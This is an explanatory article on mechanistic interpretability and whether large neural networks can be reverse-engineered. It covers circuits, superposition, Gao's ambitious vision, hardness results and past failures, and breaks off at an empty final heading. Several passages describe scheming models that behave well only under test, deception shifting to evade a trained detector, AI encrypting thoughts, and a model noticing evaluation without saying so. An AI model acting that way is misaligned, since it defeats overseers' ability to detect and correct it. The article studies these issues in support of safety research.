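# Can large neural networks be reverse-engineered, and how should uncertain interpretability results be presented?

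## What reverse-engineering a neural network means

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of machine-learning research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Its central activity is reverse-engineering, in which researchers try to work out the procedure a trained network carries out and describe it in terms people can follow. They have to work it out because nobody wrote it down. Engineers choose the network's general design and training data, and an automatic process then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough.

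Anyone who has the numbers that make up a neural network can repeat every multiplication and addition that leads from an input to an output. But a record of billions of multiplications explains very little to a human reader. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes a 2021 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, which compared reverse-engineering a network to recovering readable source code from a compiled program, the form a machine runs. In both cases the low-level instructions are exact and available. But the comparison assumes that there is a readable description to recover. A compiled program was made from source code, whereas a trained network was not, and researchers disagree about whether the largest networks have a readable description at all.

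### The parts of a network

A neural network takes in a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list from the one before. The basic unit of a layer is the neuron. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a fixed function. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, the neuron's output is then

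ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

Training sets the weights w and the bias b, which then stay the same for every input. The neuron's output, called its activation, changes with the input. In the comparison with software, the weights correspond to the program and the activations to the values of its variables during one run.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. Each layer adds to these numbers, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. A layer has an attention part and an MLP ("multilayer perceptron") part. The attention part moves information between positions in the text, so that at the word "it", for instance, the model can bring in information from the noun that "it" stands for. The MLP part works on each position separately and contains the neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal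 and colleagues, 2026) defines such a neuron as one unit in the intermediate layer of the MLP, with a single number, its activation, as its output. Each neuron also has a fixed output list of numbers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes the neuron's contribution to the running total as its activation multiplied by that list. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for each possible next token.

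Researchers often use ablation to test whether part of a network matters. They switch the part off, or replace its output with a neutral value, and see what changes. If a model stops closing brackets when they silence a certain neuron, that behaviour depended on the neuron, but ablation alone does not show what the neuron was computing.

### Features and circuits

Much of the field's vocabulary goes back to *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an article by researchers then at the AI company OpenAI who had spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. *Zoom In* makes the self-described speculative claim that neural networks consist of features, which weights connect into circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear. A circuit is a set of connected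 parts that carries out one behaviour. The article also conjectures that similar features and circuits form in different networks, so that work on one model would help with the next.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" describes features as directions. If a layer has 500 neurons, its activations on one input are 500 numbers, which fix a point in a 500-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. The simplest direction is a single neuron, and the paper reports that in InceptionV1 a single neuron often sufficed to represent a feature.

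Their best-documented case is a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curved edges with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds to curves at one angle, and together they cover the full circle. To check this, the researchers had a computer adjust images to maximize a neuron's activation, and the resulting images showed curves. They also drew artificial curves and confirmed that the neurons responded only near the expected angle. When they rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, that neuron's activation faded and the neuron for the next angle became active.

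Olah and colleagues also examined the weights. The connection from an earlier, cruder curve neuron to a later one is a five-by-five grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. The large positive weights lie along the shape of the curve, while earlier neurons tuned to the opposite angle have negative weights there. A person can read this as a procedure for checking each point along the curve for a short piece of edge running the same way. They then set all the weights by hand according to this procedure, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals. This is stronger evidence than a collection of matching photographs, because an incorrect account of the weights would probably have produced neurons that failed to detect curves. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that their tests did not exclude some rare other stimulus that also activates the neurons, and that the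 circuit contained many smaller weights whose role they did not know.

Deeper in the network, they traced a circuit for dog heads. InceptionV1 keeps two mirrored pathways over several layers, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. Each pathway suppresses the other, and a later set of neurons responds to heads facing either way. The researchers had weaker evidence that such features recur across networks. They had seen curve neurons in three other image models, AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, and called this evidence anecdotal.

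A neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1 posed a problem for the proposal because it responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The images that most activated it showed recognisable eyes and whiskers, furry legs or shiny car fronts, with no blend of them. The researchers therefore rejected the explanation that the neuron was detecting a shared feature that people overlook. They called such neurons polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

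Polysemantic neurons make it hard to read circuits from weights. A strong weight from a wheel neuron to a car neuron is easy to interpret. But when a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which can't be considered one at a time. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), a later study of the same network, describes these neurons as a roadblock for the original project.

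### Superposition

*Zoom In* also offered an explanation. In one layer of InceptionV1, the authors found a neuron that detected cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. They expected a better car neuron in the next layer, but found the car signal spread over a number of neurons that mostly detected dogs. The network had a clean car feature and then mixed it with others, which suggested to them that the mixing served to save neurons. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear in the same picture. These two examples became standard in the field, but in October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread both.

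The superposition hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes this from polysemanticity, with which it is easily confused. Researchers observe polysemanticity when a neuron responds to more than one feature, and superposition is one possible cause. For example, one feature could raise the activation of two neurons equally, while another raises the first neuron's activation and lowers the second's. Each neuron responds to both features and so looks polysemantic, but the two features fit into two dimensions without overlapping, and a change of axes separates them perfectly. In superposition, there are more features than dimensions, so no change of axes can separate them all perfectly.

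*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied the effect in networks small enough to understand completely. Each network receives a list x of feature values, compresses it into a shorter list h = Wx, and then approximately reconstructs the original as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Each column of W is the direction that the network assigns to one feature. To recover a feature, the network measures how far h points along that feature's direction.

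If three features, A, B and C, share two dimensions and are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement places their directions 120 degrees apart. If each direction has length 1, the overlap between any two is the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −0.5. With the bias b at zero, when A alone is active with value 1, the reading for A is 1 and the readings for B and C are −0.5 each. The readings for B and C are errors, since both features are absent, but the ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the network recovers the input exactly.

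If A and B are both active, each feature's reading is the sum of 1 from its own presence and −0.5 from the other's, or 0.5. The cut-off can't correct this, because 0.5 is also a value a feature could have. If all three features are active, their directions cancel and every reading is zero.

| Active features | Readings for A, B, C | After the cut-off | Correct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
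| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The arrangement is therefore worth having only if features rarely coincide. The alternative is to give A and B a dimension each and leave C out, which causes error only when C is present. Suppose that each feature is either off (0) or on (1), independently of the others, and that we measure error by its square. If each feature is on for one input in a hundred, two or more coincide on only about 3 inputs in 10,000. The triangle then has an average error of about 0.00015, while leaving C out has an average error of 0.01, about 66 times as much. If each feature is on half the time, two or more coincide on half of all inputs, and the triangle does slightly worse than leaving C out (0.56 against 0.50). If each is on for nine inputs in ten, the triangle does far worse (2.3 against 0.9).

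The example also shows how polysemantic neurons might arise. The first of the two numbers in h rises for A and falls for both B and C, so someone who looked only at that number would have trouble saying what it was for.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks that behaved in line with this reasoning. When a network had five features to represent in two dimensions and the features were often active, it kept the two most important and ignored the rest. When all five mattered equally and each was active on one input in twenty, the network arranged them as a regular pentagon. Larger versions arranged features as tetrahedra and pairs of opposite directions. A network without the ReLU could not discard the small errors, so it kept only as many features as it had dimensions.

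Large models have much more room than this. In two dimensions, a third direction must overlap heavily with at least one of the others, but a space of thousands of dimensions contains enormous numbers of nearly perpendicular directions, so each overlap can be slight. Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can happen in networks they had designed with rare, independent features. They suggested that real networks may be noisy imitations of much larger ones in which every feature would have its own neuron, but said it was very unclear how far their results carry over to real networks.

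If the hypothesis is right, individual neurons are the wrong units to study, and researchers need some way to undo the overlap. One method is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned list, hoping that each item corresponds to one feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract a large number of readable features from a one-layer language model. Researchers still dispute whether such items are the network's real parts.

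### Three claims about understanding

Understanding a neural network can mean several things, including explaining one behaviour, having a readable list of its parts, and having a complete account of the model. People who argue about whether researchers understand a network, or ever will, often confuse these three.

The dog-head circuit explains one behaviour, how InceptionV1 recognises a dog's head whichever way the dog is looking. Other people can test this explanation, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will happen when they change its weights. Olah and colleagues acknowledged a trade-off between precision and scope, since statements about a circuit cover far less than statements about the behaviour of the whole model. For example, the dog-head circuit does not help explain how the same network recognises a teapot.

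A readable list of parts would be much broader. If researchers had a correct one-line description of every neuron in a model, or of every feature in a sparse autoencoder, they could say what the model was representing for any input. They would not yet know how it gets from some of those representations to others, because that depends on the weights, and two successive layers of 10,000 neurons can have 100 million weights between them. There might also be too many features for people to understand. Olah (2023) raised this problem in *Interpretability Dreams* and hoped that features fall into families, as curve neurons do by angle, so that people could navigate them like a large but orderly database. Most of his examples came from image models, and he wrote that superposition had made such structure much harder to find in language models.

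A complete account would have to explain still more. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a review of the field, describes the aim as a full specification of the network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode, the informal outline that programmers write before the program itself. Such an account would cover inputs that nobody has tried, which is why it attracts people who worry about safety. Olah's examples of what they would like to establish include that a model will never lie, which no number of successful tests can prove. He thought that a complete set of features might give researchers something to enumerate over, and so a way to reason about everything the model could do, but he called the idea vague and highly speculative.

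Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence about the others. Researchers can explain one circuit without understanding the rest of the model, and they can label every part of a model without being able to predict what the parts do together. The weights are already a complete description of the model, so the difficulty is in finding a description that is both complete and readable. In 2020, Olah and colleagues thought that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about a model's behaviour down into statements about circuits and check them there. They had done this for a few circuits in one image classifier, and they left open how much effort the same programme would take in a model with billions of weights.

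## The view that full understanding is possible

Ambitious interpretability aims to explain completely how a network works. In December 2025, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended that aim in a personal essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. A few days earlier, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind had published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which described their team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to work on particular safety problems.

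Gao grants that full understanding "might not even be possible", but he presents pursuing it as a big bet that would bring large benefits if it succeeded. Such a bet can be worth making even when success is unlikely, and much of his essay is about the benefits. Judging how likely success is requires other evidence, some of it his own.

### What full understanding would be worth

Gao compares interpretability with two ways of finding a bug in a program. A programmer can add commands that print values, run the program and read the output. Each run gives only a little information, and the programmer may piece it together into a wrong picture. With a debugger, the programmer can pause the program and inspect anything in memory. In Gao's experience, people who switch to a debugger suddenly notice many wrong assumptions they didn't know they were making.

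Testing a model through its outputs resembles the first method. Gao uses scheming, in which a model conceals aims its developers would reject, as an example of where such testing falls short. A model that always behaves well and one that does so only when tested can give the same answers on every test, so more tests of the same kind won't tell them apart. But the computations behind those answers must differ somewhere.

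Olah gave an example of how people mislead themselves when they do not know the mechanism. Suppose a researcher expects an image model to contain a dog-head detector and trains a linear probe, a simple classifier, to find one in a layer's activations. The probe may succeed one layer too early by using that layer's detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. Together these predict a dog's head very accurately, but the network has not yet combined them into a dog-head detector. The researcher would then wrongly report that the layer has one.

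Both examples show why it helps to see the mechanism. But a debugger is useful because programmers can read what it displays, including the names they gave the variables. Researchers can already inspect every number in a network, but the numbers aren't labeled. The comparison also fits partial understanding rather well, since programmers routinely fix bugs in programs they have never read in full. A commenter on Gao's essay said that a plan for debugging would look quite different from a plan for full understanding.

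Gao's other main reason is that he expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, to look very different from current models, and he wants knowledge that will still apply to it. He compares a safety method that works for unknown reasons to a program that someone fixed by changing settings until the bug went away. Nobody can predict when such a fix will fail. People who know why a method works can better predict which changes would break it, and may get some warning. Gao thinks many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point.

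This is a good argument for understanding causes, but less clearly one for complete understanding. A complete account of one model would consist mostly of details about that model, which a successor is least likely to share. General principles would carry over better, and researchers might find them without explaining everything. How much carries over at all is an empirical question that depends on how similar different networks are inside.

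### The ceiling on partial methods

Another commenter on the essay wrote that many safety methods come down to finding a signal of bad behaviour and optimising against it, and argued that this limits how useful a partial signal can be. Suppose a detector measures how far a model's activations point along one direction, which researchers have linked to deception, and developers train the model to keep that reading low. The reading can fall because the model stops deceiving people, or because it represents the deception along some other direction. The detector gives the same low reading in both cases, so the training does not favour the first. The more the developers optimise against the detector, the less reliably a low reading indicates that the model is not deceiving people.

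The commenter acknowledged that the signal degrades more slowly when the detector has less influence on the model. If developers train eight models without the detector and then choose the one with the lowest reading, the detector affects only one choice among eight, whereas building it into training lets it affect every update to the weights. A third commenter thought the argument understated the danger, because in the worst case an AI might encrypt its thoughts and leave nothing for a detector to find.

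On this view, full understanding should ultimately let researchers do more, for two reasons. They could trace a fault to its cause and correct it there, instead of lowering a detector's reading. Their methods might also be harder to evade, even under the same pressure. The commenter raised the second reason only as a possibility, and the detector example suggests why it might hold. If researchers could account for everything in the model, a computation that moved to where the detector missed it would still appear elsewhere in their account.

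That protection depends on the account being nearly complete. If researchers can explain 90% of a network's computation, training can still move a behaviour into the 10% they can't explain. This is a reason to want a complete account, but it isn't evidence that one is possible. Developers can also avoid some of the problem by using a detector only for inspection and not in training.

The commenter separately addressed whether the work could succeed in time, citing reasonably promising research programmes, the chance that advanced AI is more than a few years away, and the prospect of automating much of the labour. The commenter counted a programme as promising if it could lead somewhere given ten years of effort and perhaps a great deal of AI labour. Because this standard allows ten years, a reader who expects advanced AI sooner could accept the ceiling argument and still put the effort elsewhere.

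### Measuring progress

Gao argues that researchers pursuing ambitious interpretability can tell whether they are getting closer to full understanding, even without a watertight definition of it. This matters because a field that can't measure its progress can spend years on an impossible goal. He describes two kinds of test.

One kind of test checks explanations of features. A researcher writes an explanation of when a feature activates, and another person or a model uses only that explanation to predict the feature's activation on new text. The researcher then runs the original model with the predicted activations in place of the real ones. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before. The other kind checks explanations of circuits. Causal scrubbing, for instance, scrambles the activations that should be irrelevant if the explanation is right and measures how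 much the model's performance drops.

According to Gao, every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so researchers use weaker tests and try to move gradually to stronger ones. He regards this as healthy, because the field has not run out of demanding measures. But researchers have little incentive to adopt stricter tests, because a circuit that passes one may look no more impressive than an older circuit that passed an easier test, and few people want to write a paper about such a result. To correct this, Gao wants the field to value rigour more.

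The strictest tests would also read zero if full understanding were impossible, so the zero is weaker evidence for this view than it may appear. It does show that researchers could recognise a large advance if they made one. But when every method scores zero, researchers can't tell which is closer, so they get their useful feedback from weaker tests. Nobody knows whether steady gains on those will eventually raise scores on the strictest ones. Gao points out that AI capabilities advanced very quickly although nobody could define general intelligence precisely. But AI models went on to do well on tests they had once failed, and by his own account, interpretability had not reached that stage on its strictest tests.

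Gao has stronger evidence of progress on the weaker tests. In 2022, researchers published a circuit for a simple behaviour, choosing the right name to complete a sentence. The circuit included more than two dozen attention heads (units of the attention part of a layer) with 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels in total, and it left the MLP parts unexplained. Gao and his colleagues have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and he estimates that a person can often understand such a circuit fully in a day. Their test was also slightly stricter. They replaced everything outside the circuit with average values from general text, whereas the earlier study used averages from examples of the task, which can preserve some information about the task.

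These circuits came from new models that the team trained with most weights fixed at zero, so the comparison with 2022 is between different kinds of model. Gao acknowledges this and guesses that researchers can extend the technique to existing models. He also reports that randomly chosen neurons and connections in the new models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. The result is good evidence that some behaviours have short explanations in networks designed to make those explanations short, but much weaker evidence about whole networks or networks not designed that way.

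Gao does not expect this technique to reach the largest models by itself. He hopes researchers will first build a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, and learn from it how to build an interpretable GPT-2, and so on. One commenter wanted to start with even simpler models, fully understanding those with one layer before moving to two layers and then four. GPT-1 had about 117 million parameters, the numbers that training sets. A model with a trillion is more than 8,000 times as large, so the plan relies on each step making the next one easier.

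### Why large models might be tractable

In 2023, Olah gave reasons to think the work might become less laborious. He hoped researchers would build more convenient descriptions on top of features and circuits, and he didn't expect people to understand a large model one circuit at a time. Features and circuits would then be like machine instructions. Programmers can translate their code into machine instructions when they need to check something, but they seldom think at that level.

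Such descriptions are possible only if networks have larger-scale structure. His main example was feature families, and he noted that the weights connecting one family to another often follow the same pattern as the families themselves. When they do, a researcher can describe many connections with a single rule. He also thought families could be quite abstract. For example, researchers had found language-model neurons that each responded to a particular token in a particular language, so two variables, token and language, might describe the whole group.

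Olah also saw signs that related neurons group together during training. Some image models split a layer into parallel branches, and related neurons tend to end up in the same branch, a little like regions in a brain. A small experiment found similar groupings in the connections of a network without branches. The pattern broke down in later layers, and Olah thought this was probably because superposition mixes unrelated features and hides the groups. He expected the groups to reappear once researchers could undo superposition.

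Olah also hoped that features and circuits recur across models, the earlier conjecture he called universality. If it held strongly, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features. If it mostly failed, they would have to study a few important models and hope that developers stopped replacing them every year. He thought some universality was likely. Gao's argument about future systems depends on a good deal of universality, because a method for understanding one network is of limited use in another that is organised differently.

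Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, by Eric Ho, adds some evidence of orderly structure, though Goodfire sells interpretability research and so has a stake in the answer. Goodfire's researchers recovered species' places on the tree of life from the activations of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences. Other researchers found that language models represent numbers along a helix, a spiral that lets them add by rotating. Ho also argues that networks should be easier to study than living things, because researchers can observe every part of them perfectly and repeat any experiment. He guessed that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full time, so progress may have been slow partly because few people were working on it.

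The access is an advantage, and it weakens any claim that networks are unknowable in principle. But biologists have learned an enormous amount without fully explaining any animal, so the comparison with biology better supports the hope of understanding much of a network than the hope of understanding all of it. The helix and the tree of life show that some parts of some networks have a simple form, but they don't show how much of the network does. Ho concedes that nobody knows how much of a model's behaviour researchers can ultimately explain. Cammarata, also at Goodfire, made the much stronger claim in October 2026 that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models.

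The larger project could also fail even if the local work succeeds. A mathematician commenting on Gao's essay asked whether researchers might find good explanations for every small region of a model's possible inputs but no single explanation that covers them all. Olah's larger structures would have to join these explanations. His examples make that plausible for parts of image models, but he wrote that the safety goal had a significant chance of not working.

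If human-readable structure proves insufficient, AI systems could do much of the analysis. Olah thought this might be very important, since interpretability could then speed up along with AI. But he worried that people might get an answer without understanding it, as happened with the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians proved with a computer calculation too long for anyone to follow. He also worried that people would need to trust the AI that was checking other AIs. He therefore wanted to keep the analysis purely human if at all possible, though he mentioned a possible middle ground in which AI speeds up the research and humans still verify the important parts. Automation therefore makes a complete description more likely, but leaves open whether any person would understand it.

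### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that he would bet strongly on an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. He meant an examination with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to deceive or seek power, even in very advanced models. Anthropic also set a goal that interpretability would reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

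Amodei based the forecast on recent progress. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and had begun to trace circuits. In one exercise, a team planted a flaw in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with help from interpretability tools. He also wrote that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the features found so far would be about 3% of the total or less.

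Amodei's forecast could come true without anyone fully understanding a model, just as an MRI scan can find tumours without explaining how the body works. He described the long-term goal as a scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, but the test he set was reliable diagnosis. Achieving that by 2035 would prove his forecast right without answering Gao's question.

In his later essays, Amodei is still hopeful but writes more about the shortage of time. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he presented interpretability as one of several defences against AI that acts against human interests, alongside careful training, monitoring and legislation. He compared a model to a watch that ticks normally but has a worn part, which its owner can discover only by opening the case. By then Anthropic was using interpretability in audits of new models before release. In *We Must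 Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he warned that AI had begun to advance drastically faster and could outrun people's ability to understand and control it, and he argued for slowing down to gain time for safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he wrote that whether developers lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it.

The tools have moved towards the scan he described. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model internally registered that it was being evaluated but did not mention it. The researchers confirmed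 such findings by independent methods, which matters because the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions. The method gives auditors a readable account of what an activation contains, but they would need other methods to learn how the network computed it.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but that over the past year it had turned substantially towards research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He explained the change by present needs, such as investigating misbehaviour by deployed models and monitoring reasoning that models no longer write out. These reasons concern urgency and would apply even if full understanding were achievable with more time.

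## The view that large networks cannot be reverse-engineered

Some researchers doubt that more time would bring full understanding. In his essay forecasting an "MRI for AI", Amodei noted that for decades the conventional wisdom was that nobody could understand what happens inside a neural network. A month later, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott defended a similar view in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an article for the online publication AI Frontiers. They argued that large networks are too complex for this kind of analysis, and cited more than a decade of disappointing results as evidence.

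### Compression

The weights of the most advanced models fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can use has to be short. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a paragraph could capture what such a model does, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model instead. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem long ago.

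People who hold this view accept that researchers can summarize a model by describing its main features, but think the summary would leave out unusual cases that no simple rule handles correctly. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle those cases, which are often the risky ones. For example, the summary "this model refuses dangerous requests" could be right about a million requests but wrong about one that leads to serious harm.

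However, much of a model may consist of stored facts, and a person can understand a store of facts without summarising it. For example, one sentence can explain how a telephone directory works without listing its entries. Researchers might similarly describe how a model stores and retrieves birthplaces, and leave the birthplaces themselves in a searchable index. The model would still need every entry, so a short explanation of it does not imply that a much smaller model could do the same job.

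We also have reason to expect some regularity in any network that works well on new examples. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a network can memorise random data but can't generalise from it, because random data contains no pattern to learn. A network that generalises must have learned patterns, which a shorter description can capture. They add that a shorter description may not be easier to understand. A zip file, for example, is smaller than the original document but much harder to read.

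Hendrycks and Hiscott report that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers. They take this as a reason to study patterns of activity across many neurons instead of individual parts. But the finding also suggests that there is less to explain than a model's file size implies.

An index works for facts because each entry can be understood on its own. Unusual cases are harder to handle this way because the exceptions to a rule, such as one about when to refuse a request, may depend on one another and on context. The compression argument is therefore strong against a one-paragraph explanation but weaker against a long, well-organised one that people consult a page at a time.

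### Hidden detail

The commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* who distinguished debugging from full understanding also argued that full understanding is unattainable, even in a weaker form where one person could answer any question about an AI system without handing it to another system. The commenter's reasoning was that the world is very detailed, AI models take on much of that detail, and no human mind can hold it all.

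A more modest aim is for the person to be able to answer any one question, given plenty of time to look up what is relevant. The commenter thought this was also impossible if the answer had to be certain. A certain answer to even one question requires an account of the whole model. For example, to be sure that a model will never reveal a password, the person must understand the part that normally protects passwords and also show that nothing elsewhere in the model overrides it under any unusual condition.

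The remaining option is to settle for good but inconclusive arguments. The commenter was once more optimistic about these, but came to think that self-repair and negative heads make them hard in practice. In self-repair, later parts of a network compensate when researchers switch off an earlier part. Negative heads are attention heads that push against the answer the rest of the model favours.

Suppose that one head adds 3 points to the score of the correct word, and that a later negative head responds by subtracting 2. If researchers switch off the first head, the second stops subtracting, so the score falls by only 1 point. The researchers would conclude that the first head contributes 1 point when it actually contributes 3. In a model with thousands of heads, they can't assume that a part with a small measured effect does little.

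This argument is convincing against claims of certainty but less so against claims of confidence. The small circuits that Gao's team found still did their tasks with the rest of the network averaged out. That is direct evidence that nothing elsewhere in the network was necessary on the inputs they tested, though it doesn't cover other inputs. The commenter replied that anyone who settles for this kind of evidence is doing pragmatic interpretability under another name. This is partly a dispute about labels, and the commenter liked most of the ambitious research programmes and thought it plausible that the two sides would support much the same work.

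People could also let a computer search the rest of the model for anything that would invalidate their answer. Whether a computer could finish such a search is a mathematical question.

### Computational hardness

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to find circuits in multilayer perceptrons, which are also components of language models. They defined a circuit as a subset of the network's neurons. In one of their problems, the computer receives a network, one input and a size limit, and must find a circuit within that limit that, with every other neuron off, gives the same output as the whole network.

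The obvious method is to try every subset of neurons, but a network of only 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ subsets. Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. On the standard assumption that P differs from NP, this means no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size.

They also showed that, under similar assumptions, the problem remains intractable even when the network has few layers and the circuit is small. A fast algorithm can't guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, nor can it meet every percentage margin a user might set. Allowing the algorithm occasional mistakes doesn't make the problem tractable either.

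The problem is even harder if the circuit must match the network on every possible input. A computer can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it once, but checking a match everywhere requires ruling out a disagreement on any input, and a network that takes 300 yes-or-no values has more than 10⁹⁰ possible inputs. This difficulty is a mathematical counterpart of the commenter's worry about hidden structure.

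| What the computer must find | For given inputs | For all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A small circuit that reproduces the output by itself | NP-complete | Harder: complete for a class above NP |
| A small set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | At least as hard as NP |
| A small set of neurons that, given their activations from another input, makes the network produce that input's output | NP-complete | At least as hard as NP |
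| A circuit of any size that reproduces the output, with one neuron it can't do without | Polynomial time | Open |
| Neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not to another | Polynomial time | Open |

The fourth problem is easy because it can be solved by switching neurons off one at a time. The whole network gives the right output, so if the output is wrong once every neuron is off, it must first go wrong when some particular neuron is switched off. The neurons still on just before that step form a working circuit, and that circuit needs the neuron switched off next. Finding it takes at most one run per neuron, but the circuit may contain many other neurons it doesn't need. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automated method, which removes one component at a time when the effect is small, succeeds because it solves this easier problem.

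These results concern the worst case. Proofs that a problem is hard typically translate a known hard problem into it, so a method that could always find the circuit quickly could also solve the known problem quickly. This shows that every fast method fails on some networks, but training may rarely or never produce such networks. Other NP-complete problems are often manageable in practice. One is satisfiability, the problem of determining whether some combination of true and false values meets a list of logical conditions. Existing programs solve it reasonably well in many practical cases. Adolfi and colleagues note that researchers could translate the single-input circuit problem into satisfiability and use those programs. They could not do the same for the version that covers all inputs.

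Trained networks might also have structure that makes circuits easier to find. For example, a search is more likely to succeed if a network contains many different circuits for the same behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, since existing methods often disagree with one another and often find circuits that don't match the model's behaviour. Developers can also train a network to have small circuits, as Gao's team did. The hardness results are therefore much stronger evidence against a general method with guarantees for any network than against finding useful circuits in particular ones.

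### The track record

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from experience. They list five approaches that caused excitement and then disappointed:

- Feature visualisation, the method that gave Olah and colleagues their images of curves, often produced strange pictures that matched no clear human concept, and many neurons were polysemantic.
- Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a decision, sometimes hardly changed when researchers replaced a model's weights with random numbers.
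- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, but the pattern disappeared when researchers used a different collection of text.
- Researchers at DeepMind spent months on a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the parts they identified did less well when the format of the task changed slightly.
- Sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

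They conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that planners should assume the approach will fail.

Saliency maps are an example of a method that can look convincing but explain nothing. The simplest maps use gradients to show, for each pixel, how much the model's score for a label such as "bird" would change if that pixel changed slightly. A variant called guided backpropagation works backwards through the network in the same way but sets negative values to zero at each ReLU.

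In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a model has learned. In one test, they replaced an image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and redrew the maps at each stage. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, but maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same, even though the network had lost everything it had learned.

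In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can't have learned what a zero looks like, and it does no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant. The researchers also found its maps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained model. A map that outlines a bird therefore may not show that the model used the bird, since an edge detector would outline it too.

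However, plain gradients and GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network, passed both tests. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that all the tested methods that left gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result also depends on the task. Even guided backpropagation passed when each image contained two objects and only one determined the label. This may be because the maps of a trained network and a random one can both outline the object in a single-object image when there is nothing else to highlight. The same paper notes that researchers generally don't know what the correct map would be. Passing the test therefore shows that a map depends on the model, but not that it correctly explains the model's output.

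Saliency maps are also weak evidence about whether networks can be reverse-engineered, since they point to parts of the input and don't describe the computation. The BERT and Chinchilla cases are more relevant because researchers' claims about particular parts of those networks held only under narrow conditions. Researchers found these faults by testing one another's methods, which shows that the field can correct itself. The faults also give outsiders good reason to doubt the next striking result until someone has tried to refute it.

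### Concepts that people lack

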